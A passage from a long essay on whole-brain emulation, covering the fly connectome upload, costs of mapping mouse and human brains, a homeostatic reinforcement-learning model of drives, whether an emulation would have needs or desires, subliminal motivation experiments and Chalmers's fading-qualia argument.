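Some people worried about the flies' welfare. Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the uploaded fly experiences, and that his company was working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". On the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen argued that a full copy of a fly's brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain, and asked whether such copies might spare billions of laboratory flies. After reading Eon's technical post, Braathen became much less confident that the model was a full copy.

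The worry returned with the games in September. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who thought people were torturing the virtual fly. He replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

Judging whether these models are conscious requires a theory of consciousness, but some of the usual behavioural signs of suffering are easier to check. One is learning to avoid a place linked with something unpleasant, as the mice in the hunger experiments did. Activity in the bitter-sensing neurons of Eon's fly can stop it feeding, but its connections never change, so it cannot learn to avoid the place where it tasted something bitter. This is a reason to doubt that the copy is complete, but it does not settle whether the fly feels anything when it tastes something bitter.

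### Towards mice and humans

No one has made a synapse-level map of a whole mouse brain, so there is no mouse counterpart to the fly model. By 2025, the largest detailed maps of mouse and human cortex each covered about one cubic millimetre, which is roughly one part in 500 of a mouse's brain and one part in 1.2 million of a human's.

The male fly gives a sense of the work involved. Berg and colleagues ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres, and checking the neurons took an estimated 44 person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The table scales these figures up in proportion, allowing one byte for each point in the image:

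| | Male fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,691 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Image data | 160 terabytes | about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | about 2,300 exabytes |
| Checking at the fly's rate | 44 person-years | about 18,000 person-years | about 23 million person-years |
| Cost at $100 a neuron | $17 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

These are rough extrapolations. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a fly's or a young fish's, which would raise the cost, but better software could lower it greatly. Januszewski and Jain report that artificial training data has already made their reconstruction system faster and more accurate. They expect to help map a complete zebrafish brain and part of a mouse's, but describe modelling the human brain as "out of reach".

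Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, clusters of graphics processors have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. The main hardware limits at that scale are memory and the speed of links between processors. But no one has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings in mice follow about a million cortical neurons, but they use a slower signal that does not reliably show individual spikes. Measurements of neuromodulators are much sparser.

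Zebrafish may be the first vertebrates to offer a better combination of brain activity and wiring data. Their larvae are transparent, and Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset of both from the same fish. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, having both from one animal raised neuroscientists' confidence in emulation.

Forecasts for emulating a mouse brain differ by decades. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Eon planned to do it within two years, whereas the neuroscientists' median estimate in that survey was around 2065. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of emulation. Eon called its fly an upload while acknowledging that hunger and learning were largely missing. A mouse emulation held to the same standard would be much easier to build than one that remembered the original mouse's life.

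A mouse emulation built by the fly model's rules would include the AgRP neurons and their connections, but it would treat these neurons as ordinary inhibitory cells because they release GABA. It would have no ghrelin to excite them when the stomach was empty, and no NPY to keep the mouse eating after they stopped firing.

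## Whether an emulation without a living body would need anything

A mouse emulation without ghrelin would also have no stomach, so its builders might reasonably say that it has no use for food. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) makes the same point about people, whose emulations would not need the oxygen and nutrients that a living body supplies to the brain. But a faithful emulation would still copy the parts of the brain that make an animal look for food, so it could have a drive to eat even though it didn't need food.

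### Bodily needs, computing needs and copied drives

A living person needs food, water, oxygen and sleep, while an emulation would need electricity, working hardware, intact data and someone to maintain them. The urges copied from a human brain would not match these needs. The brain has no mechanism for craving electricity, so an emulation would feel no urge to seek it when power ran low. It could still want electricity once it knew that it depended on power, much as a diabetic wants insulin without having an appetite for it.

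Losing oxygen damages a brain within minutes, but an emulation that lost power would stop and could later carry on from there if someone had saved its state. Linssen and Lemmens expect an emulation restored from a backup to notice only a gap, though it would lose more memories if the backup were older. They consider an emulation dead only if its model stops running irreversibly, for example because the data are lost. They also quote Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation or change its mental state. Protection from tampering might therefore matter more to an emulation than a steady power supply.

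An emulation might need sleep even without a body. If people think badly after three nights awake because of changes inside the brain, a faithful emulation would have to copy those changes, and it would think badly too. It would then need sleep, or something else that reversed the changes. Food is different because an emulated neuron doesn't run out of fuel unless its builders make it do so.

### A formula for drives

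Brunton and colleagues made their fly walk using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that requires a score to maximise. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the designer of a standard model decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive the reward from the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

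Each of these conditions has a current level *L* and a set point *S*, the level that suits the animal best. The drive *D* measures how far the body is from its set points:

*D = (Σ |Sᵢ − Lᵢ|^n)^(1/m)*

The sum runs over all the regulated conditions, and *n* and *m* are constants that determine how sharply the drive grows as the body gets further from its set points. The reward for eating or drinking something is the resulting fall in the drive:

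*reward = D(before) − D(after)*

Take a single condition, energy, with a set point of 100, and let *n* be 4 and *m* be 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from 100. A meal that raises the level by 20 has a very different value depending on when the animal eats it:

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,600 | 60 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
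| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 400 | −400 |

At level 90, the meal takes the animal as far above the set point as it had been below, so the animal ends up no closer to it. At level 100, the meal leaves the animal farther from the set point than before.

Drives also interfere with each other. Suppose the animal's energy and water are both at 60, with the same set point. The meal now reduces the drive from about 2,263 to 1,649, so thirst has roughly halved the meal's reward, from 1,200 to about 614. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one shortage weakens the appetite for something else, such as hunger reducing sexual behaviour.

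The formula also accounts for caution. From level 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 gives a reward of 1,200. A gamble with an even chance of a meal of 40 or nothing provides the same amount of food on average, but it gives a reward of 1,600 only half the time, for an average of 800.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that pursues these rewards will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it values early rewards more than late ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, then for any path that ends at the set point:

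*total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total later drive*

The total later drive is discounted in the same way. Because the starting drive is fixed, an animal can increase its total reward only by reducing the drive that follows. With *γ* at 0.9, an animal at level 60 that eats two meals in a row earns 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560. If it waits one step before starting, it earns 1,404. Without discounting, it would earn 1,600 either way and have no reason to hurry, however hungry it was.

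### Three bodies for the same brain

Under this model, an emulation would inherit its set points, at least those the brain holds, and the machinery that turns a shortage into a drive. The level has to come from a body, and the builders decide what body to provide.

The builders of an emulation cannot avoid this decision by leaving out the body's hormones. To the brain, a lack of ghrelin resembles a full stomach, while a lack of leptin resembles depleted fat stores. A brain without either hormone would receive contradictory signals, and its builders would have to find out which one prevailed.

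An animal feels the reward of food well before it has digested anything, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's effect from its taste and calculates the reward from that estimate. The actual level changes only with what the body absorbs. They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that could peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck when the water arrived in their mouths, but not when the same amount went straight into their stomachs through a tube. Water by either route was equally effective at making them stop pecking.

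With a well-simulated body, the emulation's energy level falls over the hours and rises when it eats virtual food. At level 60, it eats two meals worth 20 each, reaches 100 and stops, because a third would carry a penalty of 400. Some hours later it is hungry again. The timing would also have to be right. If the level fell ten times too slowly, the emulation might want breakfast only about once a week.

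Suppose instead that the builders freeze the signal at 60. From the taste of each meal, the emulation predicts a rise to 80, so each meal is worth 1,200. But the signal never moves, so the next meal is worth just as much, and the emulation would go on eating without ever becoming full. Keramati and Gutkin allow that the brain may correct its estimates when food with a given taste turns out to provide no nutrition. In that case the reward for eating would shrink to nothing, while the drive stayed at 1,600. The emulation would stop trying to eat, although it was as hungry as before. Betley and colleagues saw something similar in the mice whose hunger neurons they kept active with light. The mice worked for food at first, then less and less.

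If the builders hold the signal at 100, the emulation has no drive to eat, and an ordinary meal has a value of −400. But it might still eat cake if it also had the reward that Keramati and Gutkin add to explain overeating, which very tasty food gives regardless of hunger. If this reward were 500 for a slice of cake with the same energy as the meal, the slice would have a value of 100 even at the set point. Because the signal stays at 100, every later slice would have the same value.

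The same copied brain could therefore eat normally, eat endlessly, give up in frustration or eat only dessert, depending on one signal from outside the brain. Anyone who says that an emulation would or would not be hungry is assuming a particular body.

An emulation might keep some habits from its old body for a while. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the rats learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. An emulation with its energy signal held at 100 might similarly look for lunch at one o'clock until it learned that eating no longer had any benefit.

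Many human wants would probably survive without a living body. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a condition the body regulates, and that extending it to company or novelty remains a challenge. An emulation that never felt hunger or thirst could still miss its friends and want to know how a novel ends.

### How much of a body is enough

Linssen and Lemmens think an emulation would need some kind of body, though it could do without lungs and a stomach. They distinguish the body from the substrate, the physical system that carries out the brain's processes. A living person's brain is inside the body it controls, but an emulation could run on a computer in one place while its body was a robot somewhere else or a figure in a virtual world.

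Linssen and Lemmens begin their argument for a body with how the brain is organised. Many brain areas are laid out as maps of the body or the space around it, including some frontal areas involved in planning. Sensory areas also help with imagination and attention. Linssen and Lemmens add that people understand abstract ideas through physical experience, as when they say prices go "up". They conclude that the brain's higher functions cannot exist without the structures that deal with the body and the world, so a body "would remain a necessity".

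The first part of that conclusion is easier to accept than the second. The evidence gives builders a good reason to copy the whole brain, including the parts that control movement and process touch. It doesn't show that a copied adult brain would stop thinking if those parts had no body to control or receive signals from. People who become paralysed still make plans and use the metaphors they learned when they could move. An emulation with no input would be in a more extreme position and might well deteriorate, but this is a prediction about how the copied brain would behave rather than a consequence of how it is organised.

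In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that giving an emulation senses, movements and a few objects to interact with would be "a small roadblock at most", since it would be far easier than copying an entire brain. Even if the mind depends on the body so closely that a brain in a vat could not think, he says, this restricts only the surroundings in which an emulation can run.

In *To WBE or Not To WBE*, Nick Wolven, a science-fiction writer who describes himself as a layman, doubts that an enthusiast could simply add a "hunger app" to a finished brain. He argues that hunger depends on blood sugar, temperature, the state of the gut and much else, all of which change together as the body interacts with its surroundings, so it is unlike the battery gauge on a phone. He compares this with simulating a thermostat, which needs only three rules but does nothing realistic until someone supplies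 it with believable temperatures. If the simulated room starts at two million degrees and cools by one degree a day, the heating will not come on for thousands of years.

Mandelbaum is probably right about the relative amount of work, since researchers can already measure many of the signals that pass between body and brain, and there are far fewer of them than there are synapses. But a small part of the work can have a large effect on the result. Senses, limbs and some objects might be enough for thinking. Eon's fly has versions of all three, but no gut to signal that it has eaten. Linssen and Lemmens also concentrate on nerve signals, and describe giving an emulation a new body as rerouting those signals. Hormones reach the brain through the blood, so builders who followed that description exactly would leave out much of what makes a person hungry.

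### Whether a simulated shortage is a real need

Suppose an emulation has a good simulated body, its energy level has fallen, and it is looking for virtual food. Philosophers could accept all of this and still disagree about whether it needs the food.

On Wiggins's account, an emulation needs food only if going without would harm it. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, illustrates this with a hunger striker, who still needs food even though he doesn't intend to eat. Theorists of this kind think of a need as a relation between a being and its surroundings, not as a drive or urge. An emulation might therefore have a strong urge to eat without needing food.

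Wiggins's test for basic needs further weakens the emulation's case. A basic need must be "entrenched", meaning that natural laws or other unchangeable facts make harm unavoidable if the need goes unmet. A starving man can't recover unless he gets nutrients, but an operator could end the emulation's shortage by changing a stored number from 60 to 100. If the emulation needs anything, it needs relief from its hunger, and food is just one way to provide that.

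Everyday usage is looser than this. *Broad, subjective, relative*, a survey of how people without philosophical training understand basic needs, found that they were divided over whether such needs have to involve avoiding harm. Many also counted what a person requires to flourish. They might say that a hungry emulation needs food, but that would leave open whether going without food would harm it.

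Some thinkers would deny that the emulation has needs of its own. On a view associated with the philosophers Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, only systems that have to keep themselves in existence have needs. A living cell falls apart unless it constantly rebuilds itself from the materials it takes in, so food matters to the cell itself. *Mortal Computation* (2023) applies a related idea to machines, basing a machine's agency on how its hardware organises and maintains itself.

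Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio also start from survival, arguing in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. Damasio told Nautilus that a computer is "not at risk of dying, provided it has electricity". Someone could unplug it or take an axe to it, but he considers this a different kind of vulnerability from that of a body that is born, grows and declines.

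Keramati and Gutkin's simulations give this view some support. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units away from their set point and let them learn by trial and error. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from it. This looks like self-preservation, and in an animal such caution could prevent death. But the simulated agents had no life to preserve, and going further would only have increased the value of their drive.

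But builders could change that. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes simulated agents whose condition affects their ability to look after themselves, so that neglect makes recovery harder. A designer could go further and write a program that deletes an emulation and its backups when its energy reaches zero. The emulation would then need virtual food to continue existing, as a person needs real food. An emulation that had to earn money to pay for its server would depend on electricity in a similar way.

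Defenders of the self-maintenance view can reply that these dangers are artificial, because the program doesn't build or repair the hardware it runs on. A strict version of the view would therefore imply that almost no emulation has needs, since part of the appeal of emulation is that the same program can move from one computer to another. But the strict version seems too strong. A patient in intensive care depends on machines and nurses to stay alive, and nobody concludes that he needs less than other people. A defender could point out that his cells still maintain themselves, but it is hard to see why his need for air should depend on that rather than on what would happen to him without it.

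Another reply is that a frustrated drive can be harmful in itself, even if virtual food does nothing for the emulation's survival. *Harm is all you need*, an article on disputes about parents' decisions, explains that for the philosopher Joel Feinberg, to harm someone is to thwart an interest of theirs. If an emulation has an interest in eating, or at least in no longer being hungry, then freezing its hunger signal at 60 thwarts that interest for as long as the program runs. People with phantom limb pain need relief even though the limb is gone, and an emulation might likewise need relief from hunger even though it has no stomach.

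Phantom pain is bad because it hurts, so the comparison is persuasive if the emulation feels its hunger. If it feels nothing, the reply has to rely on another kind of harm. Pölzler notes that many theorists count a serious loss of normal functioning as harm, even when it isn't fatal. An emulation with permanent hunger could suffer such a loss. By the formula, if it were equally hungry and thirsty, its hunger would halve the reward of a drink, and eating would not restore that reward. It might also be unable to concentrate on a conversation or finish a game of chess. Its builders could prevent all this by correcting one signal, which is a good reason to do so even before anyone knows whether the emulation feels hungry.

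## Whether wanting something requires feeling something

An emulation whose hunger signal was stuck on might keep looking for virtual food and talk about little else. Most people would say it wanted to eat. The argument from copying depends on a similar inference, from a faithful emulation's behaviour and the causes of that behaviour to the conclusion that the emulation has motives. Someone who thinks wanting is partly a feeling can agree about the behaviour and its causes but still reject the inference.

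Suppose a faithful emulation of Nora, the tea drinker, has no conscious experience. It walks to a virtual kitchen, puts the kettle on and grumbles when there is no milk. Whether it wants tea depends on what wanting is.

### What the theories of desire imply

The table takes five theories from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire and applies each of them to this emulation.

| Theory | What it takes for Nora to want tea | Does her unfeeling emulation want tea? |
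|---|---|---|
| Action-based | She is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her tea | Yes, if it has beliefs |
| Reward-based | Her brain uses the idea of tea to drive reward-based learning | Yes |
| Interpretive | Her behaviour as a whole makes most sense if she wants tea | Yes |
| Functionalist | She has an internal state with enough of the usual causes and effects of a desire | Probably |
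| Pleasure-based | She is disposed to feel pleasure when she seems to have tea, and displeasure when she doesn't | No, if pleasure has to be felt |

Michael Smith is a prominent defender of the action-based theory. Because the theory refers to belief, it does not count mere tics as wants. A woman who stutters, for example, is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Dennis Stampe objected that the theory still counts too many dispositions as wants. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may find himself serving that way, though he does not want to lose the point.

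Some philosophers avoid Stampe's objection by defining a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action. This definition makes it less certain that the emulation has desires, because its states did not evolve. But its builders copied them from states that did, and the copies do the same job, so they can reasonably be said to have the same function.

Timothy Schroeder's reward-based theory implies that a creature that can neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it can represent things and learn in the right way. Many people find this hard to accept. The connections in Eon's fly never change, so it can't learn, and on Schroeder's account it wants nothing, however reliably it walks towards the banana. A faithful emulation would have to include learning, so it would have desires according to the theory.

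Interpretive theories, which the encyclopedia associates with Donald Davidson, attribute desires to the whole organism rather than to a particular state inside it. Daniel Dennett held a related view, that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. These theories make it easier for machines to qualify, because even a simulation whose internal causes are quite different from a brain's might have desires. Functionalists think the internal causes matter, so they have more reason to distinguish an emulation from a simulation.

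Galen Strawson, who defends a pleasure-based theory, gives two arguments for it. The first is that only a conscious being can have states that are about anything. If so, Nora's emulation has no beliefs about tea either. The second is that we can imagine creatures that can't act but are pleased or displeased by what happens, and they would seem to have desires. This example may show that wanting doesn't require a tendency to act. But to deny that the emulation wants tea, someone would have to show that a tendency to act isn't enough without feeling, and the example doesn't show that.

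Even a pleasure-based theory of desire might allow that the emulation has wants. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on The Brains Blog, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, citing the reward signals that sugar and fat trigger from the gut to the brain. An emulation could copy the effects of those signals whether or not it felt anything, though Strawson would not call them pleasure.

People often want things without feeling anything at the time. Ben may want new skates for months and rarely think about them. This is consistent with the pleasure-based theory, since Ben is still disposed to be pleased when he gets the skates. An emulation with no capacity for experience would lack even that disposition.

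### Mandelbaum's argument

Eric Mandelbaum thinks the lack of feeling might stop an upload from doing anything at all. His argument in *Everything and More* concerns a copy of the connectome, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Copying a brain's wiring may not copy its experience, and will not if the biological theory is true.
2. Desire and motivation seem to involve feeling a certain way.
3. So an upload without experience may have no desires or motivation.
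4. On many theories, nothing can have beliefs unless it also has desires, because part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to cause action.
5. So the upload may have no beliefs either, and without beliefs it would have nothing to reason from.
6. A system without motivation does nothing of its own accord.

Mandelbaum concludes that uploads might be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. He adds that this would remove much of the point of making them. People who hope to put millions of uploads to work on scientific problems expect them to have human motives. If those motives didn't survive the copying, someone would have to work out how to give the uploads goals.

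He offers a second argument, which he calls more exotic, for the conclusion about belief. Evidence against our beliefs hurts us, and we often respond by holding them more firmly. Some theorists, including Mandelbaum in other work, treat this as a defining feature of belief. If they are right, a copy that could not be hurt would have no beliefs.

Mandelbaum presents this argument as a reason for scepticism rather than a proof, and he says that the biological theory may be false. The second premise is the least secure. He supports it by saying that wanting seems to involve feeling and that being motivated feels unpleasant. This fairly describes wanting a cigarette on a long flight, but his general claim is only that "some motivations appear to have some phenomenology", which is compatible with others having none.

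The move from the third step to the sixth is also a problem. If desire includes feeling by definition, then a system without feeling has no desires, but it may still have everything else that normally comes with desire, including the tendency to act. To conclude that the system would sit idle, Mandelbaum needs the stronger claim that this tendency disappears along with the feeling. He acknowledges in a footnote that cars and calculators do things without motivation, but replies that they act on behalf of motivated designers and users. That explains why cars and calculators exist and what they are for, but not why a copied brain would need a feeling to start moving.

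The fourth step also fits awkwardly with the second, which defines belief by how it combines with desire to produce action. A faithful emulation of Nora has one state that plays the role of her belief that there is tea in the cupboard, and another that plays the role of her desire for tea. Mandelbaum could insist that the second state is not a real desire because nobody feels it. He would then have to explain why a belief must combine with a real desire rather than with a state that plays the same role.

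### Hanson's reply

In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Robin Hanson answers that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as its source brain. With artificial eyes and hands, it would seem to act just as the original person would. An employer could therefore select, train, instruct and reward it like any other worker. Hanson points out that employers never find out whether their workers' motives are real or fake, and that armies manage without knowing this about their soldiers. The emulation would also claim to have feelings, but Hanson thinks its ability to function in society doesn't depend on whether it really has them.

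Mandelbaum's former student set out a different version of the argument in the comments. In this version, experience depends on more than the connectome, because people seem to experience more than they can report. The tendencies to approach some things and avoid others depend on experience, so a copy of the connectome alone would lack them. The student thinks this argument probably fails, but Hanson's definition doesn't refute it, since such a copy would not behave like its original.

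Other readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued over the word "emulation". One asked how a model could be an emulation if it didn't behave the same way in the same situations. Another replied that it wouldn't be a proper emulation, but that people would still call a car without steering a car, for lack of a more convenient term.

Much of the disagreement comes from this difference. Hanson is talking about a model that acts like its source, whatever it takes to build one. Mandelbaum is mostly talking about a wiring-only model, and he has good reason to doubt that it would have normal motivation. But adding the missing neuromodulators and other missing parts might restore the motivated behaviour without settling whether the model felt anything.

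Hanson's reading still has some basis in the paper. When Mandelbaum turns to motivation, he supposes that the biological theory is true only of experience and asks whether the connectome could capture the rest of the mind. A commenter objected that if only experience is missing, the upload will obviously behave as if it had desires. The objection seems right as a reply to that passage.

A faithful emulation would behave the same way whether or not feelings help to cause behaviour. If Nora's feeling of wanting tea does nothing to get her to the kitchen, her emulation can go there without it. If the feeling does help, a faithful emulation must contain either the feeling or something with the same effects. Someone could object that no model can reproduce the effects of feeling, but that would challenge whether a faithful emulation is possible, not whether one would have motives.

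The remaining disagreement is about whether the unfeeling emulation really wants tea or only has a state that works like a want. It does want tea in the broad sense of "want" used here. But if wanting requires felt pleasure, nobody can say whether an emulation has wants until they know whether it has experiences.

Whether wanting requires feeling is partly a choice of words, but the choice can mislead. Hanson's employer needs to know only whether the emulation will do the work. Someone deciding whether it is cruel to keep tea from the emulation needs to know whether going without feels bad to it, and calling its state a want does not settle that.

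### Unseen faces and a soft drink

Experiments can test a related claim, that a change in what someone wants always comes with a change in what they feel. Psychologists have tried to alter people's motivation by showing them pictures too briefly for them to notice. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005), Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger tried this with 39 students and a pitcher of lemon-lime drink.

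The students first rated their thirst. They then judged whether each of a series of neutral faces was male or female. Just before each one, the screen showed another face for 16 milliseconds. In the main part of the experiment, these hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student. After eight hidden faces, the students poured and drank as much as they liked, and rated their mood either just before or just afterwards.

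The table gives the researchers' estimates for students whose thirst was well above or well below average.

| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty students: amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Thirsty students: amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Less thirsty students: amount drunk | 34 ml | 26 ml | 17 ml |
| Thirsty students: mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

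Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, yet they did not report feeling any better. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. When later asked to pick out the hidden faces from pairs, the students were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

In a second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink and then rated it. Thirsty students who sipped and rated it right after the hidden faces would pay about 38 cents for a can if the faces had been happy and 10 cents if they had been angry. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces. But the faces did not change the students' ratings of how delicious it was or their answers on a 20-item mood questionnaire. This resembles the difference between "wanting" and "liking" that Berridge, one of the researchers, had found in rats.

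The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Both samples were small. Averaged across all the students in the first study, the faces had no significant effect on pouring or drinking, so the finding depends on how their effect varied with thirst. In a second round of both studies, students who had seen happy faces saw angry ones, and vice versa, with no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that the students may have become used to the faces.

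The method has a doubtful history. Replication Index's *unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) examines a 1993 study by Murphy and Zajonc that helped to establish the use of hidden faces. In the study's first experiment, with 32 participants, all four comparisons between emotional faces and controls were just significant, which is suspiciously lucky. The post also analyses the wider research on hidden and indirect cues. About 90 per cent of the published results were significant, but the strength of the evidence implied that only about 13 per cent should have been, which suggests that many failures went unpublished. The post also reports its author's own unsuccessful attempts at similar experiments with pleasant and unpleasant pictures. This criticism is not aimed directly at the drinking study, but it is a reason to want a much larger replication before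 relying on that study.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett accepts the effect on drinking but disputes what it means. In *Affective realism*, an online note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she argues that the students did have feelings but didn't know where they came from. The mood ratings count somewhat against this, because the students only had to say how they felt, not why. But a study of 39 people could easily miss a small change in mood, so her interpretation remains possible.

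### Unseen coins

Researchers can test this with money, without relying on moods. Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, asked 18 adults in a brain scanner to squeeze a handgrip for cash. Before each squeeze, a screen showed either a pound coin or a penny for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, between two masking images. The harder the participants squeezed, the larger the share of the coin they could keep. Each person completed 270 trials.

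Participants squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, pounds also produced more activity in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain region involved in reward, and a stronger sweat response. At 17 milliseconds, only the difference in grip was significant.

How much the participants saw depends on the measure. In a separate test, they said they had seen the coin in only about 5 per cent of trials at the two shorter durations. But when they had to guess which coin it was, 12 of the 18 did better than chance at 50 milliseconds, so they must have picked up something. At 17 milliseconds all 18 were at chance, so the difference in grip at that duration is the best evidence that a coin can affect effort without the person knowing its value. When Pessiglione and colleagues analysed only the cases from both durations in which people guessed at chance,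 grip and pallidum activity were still higher for pounds.

A later experiment, *Splitting Motivation*, flashed the hidden coin to one side of the participant's view so that it reached only one half of the brain. Only the hand controlled by that half squeezed harder for larger sums. This supports the original finding and suggests that a reward can increase effort in part of the brain without the whole person deciding to try harder.

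Another of Pessiglione's results has held up less well. In 2008 he and other researchers reported that people could learn from hidden cues which choices would win them money. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, by Skora and colleagues in 2023. The attempt failed, and the team reported evidence that no unconscious learning had occurred. This failure doesn't necessarily apply to the grip experiment, in which people had to react to a cue rather than learn what it meant. It doesn't refute Schroeder's theory either, since a learning process may be unconscious even if it depends on cues that people can see.

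### From conscious people to a system without experience

If these results hold up, they count against the claim that motivation can change only through a change in feeling. They are much weaker evidence that a system that feels nothing could start to want something, because everyone in the experiments was awake and the effects appeared in people who already wanted something. The hidden faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. The people squeezing the handgrip knew that they were playing for money, and only the amount was hidden from them.

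Someone who thinks that desire requires feeling can accept the results of both experiments. The thirsty students presumably felt thirsty, and the hidden faces may only have strengthened a want that was already conscious. Participants may also have had faint experiences that they could not report. The grip experiment measured awareness by whether people could identify the coin, but someone who could not identify it might still have felt something when it appeared.

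The experiments don't support Mandelbaum's second premise either. A conscious person has both the feeling of wanting and the brain activity that usually goes with it, so finding them together doesn't show which one makes the person act. To separate them completely, researchers would need a system that they knew had no experience but that was motivated in every other way. An emulation of Nora would be ideal if they could first establish that it felt nothing.

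## Whether an emulation would have experiences

Nobody can yet establish whether an emulation of Nora would feel anything, because scientists and philosophers disagree about what experience depends on. Suppose a faithful emulation running on an ordinary computer says it is thirsty and looks for the kettle, as Nora would. Some theories of consciousness imply that its thirst would feel like hers, while others imply that the emulation would not feel thirst at all.

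### Why the right organisation might be enough

Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, and they often add that this causal organisation is a kind of computation. Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) calls this view computational functionalism and argues against it. If computational functionalism is true, a computer that runs the right program has experiences, and a faithful emulation is a strong candidate for that program.

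Two families of theories about the brain fit well with this. In global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain shares the state's content widely, so that memory, planning and speech can all use it. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious when another state represents it. Nora's thirst, for example, is conscious when her brain also registers that she is thirsty. Both mechanisms affect what a person does and says, so a faithful emulation would include them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that conventional computers appear able to implement such features.

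Seth cautions that many theories of consciousness are meant only to explain how it works in creatures that already have it. Workspace theory could be right about people without implying anything about computers. Anyone who applies it to an emulation is also assuming functionalism.

Functionalism gives much less support to the idea that today's models feel anything. A model that copies only a brain's wiring lacks much of that brain's organisation, so a functionalist has no particular reason to expect it to have the same experiences.

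### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that organisation is enough for experience is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). The paper defends "organizational invariance", the principle that if a system has experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained organisation has the same ones. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. If glial cells affect that behaviour, they are part of the organisation.

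Chalmers starts by assuming that his principle is false, then tries to show that this leads somewhere hard to believe:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, called Robot, has exactly the same organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job, including its responses to chemicals. They then replace a second neuron, and so on until the whole brain is silicon. The person's behaviour never changes.
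3. The person has experiences at the start and none at the end, so they must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
4. If they vanished at a single replacement, swapping one neuron for a chip could switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a break like that.
5. If they faded, there would be someone halfway along, called Joe, who says the basketball players' shirts are bright red but sees a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge.
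6. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible.
7. So the experiences probably never fade, and Robot is conscious after all.

John Searle, a philosopher who rejects functionalism, had already suggested a different ending. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice announce that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain is organised exactly as it would have been without the surgery, so nothing in it could correspond to a new belief that he is going blind or a new wish to say so.

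This reply seems right, at least for anyone who thinks beliefs depend on what happens in the brain. The critic then has to accept that Joe is wrong about his experience and unaware that anything has changed.

### Swapping a circuit back and forth

Joe's case doesn't show that the copy's experiences match the original's. The copy might see blue where the original sees red. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility.

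He imagines a series of brains between the person and the silicon copy, each with another tenth of its neurons replaced by chips. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbouring brains must have clearly different experiences. He then imagines surgeons building a chip version of the circuit in which those two brains differ and installing it in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.

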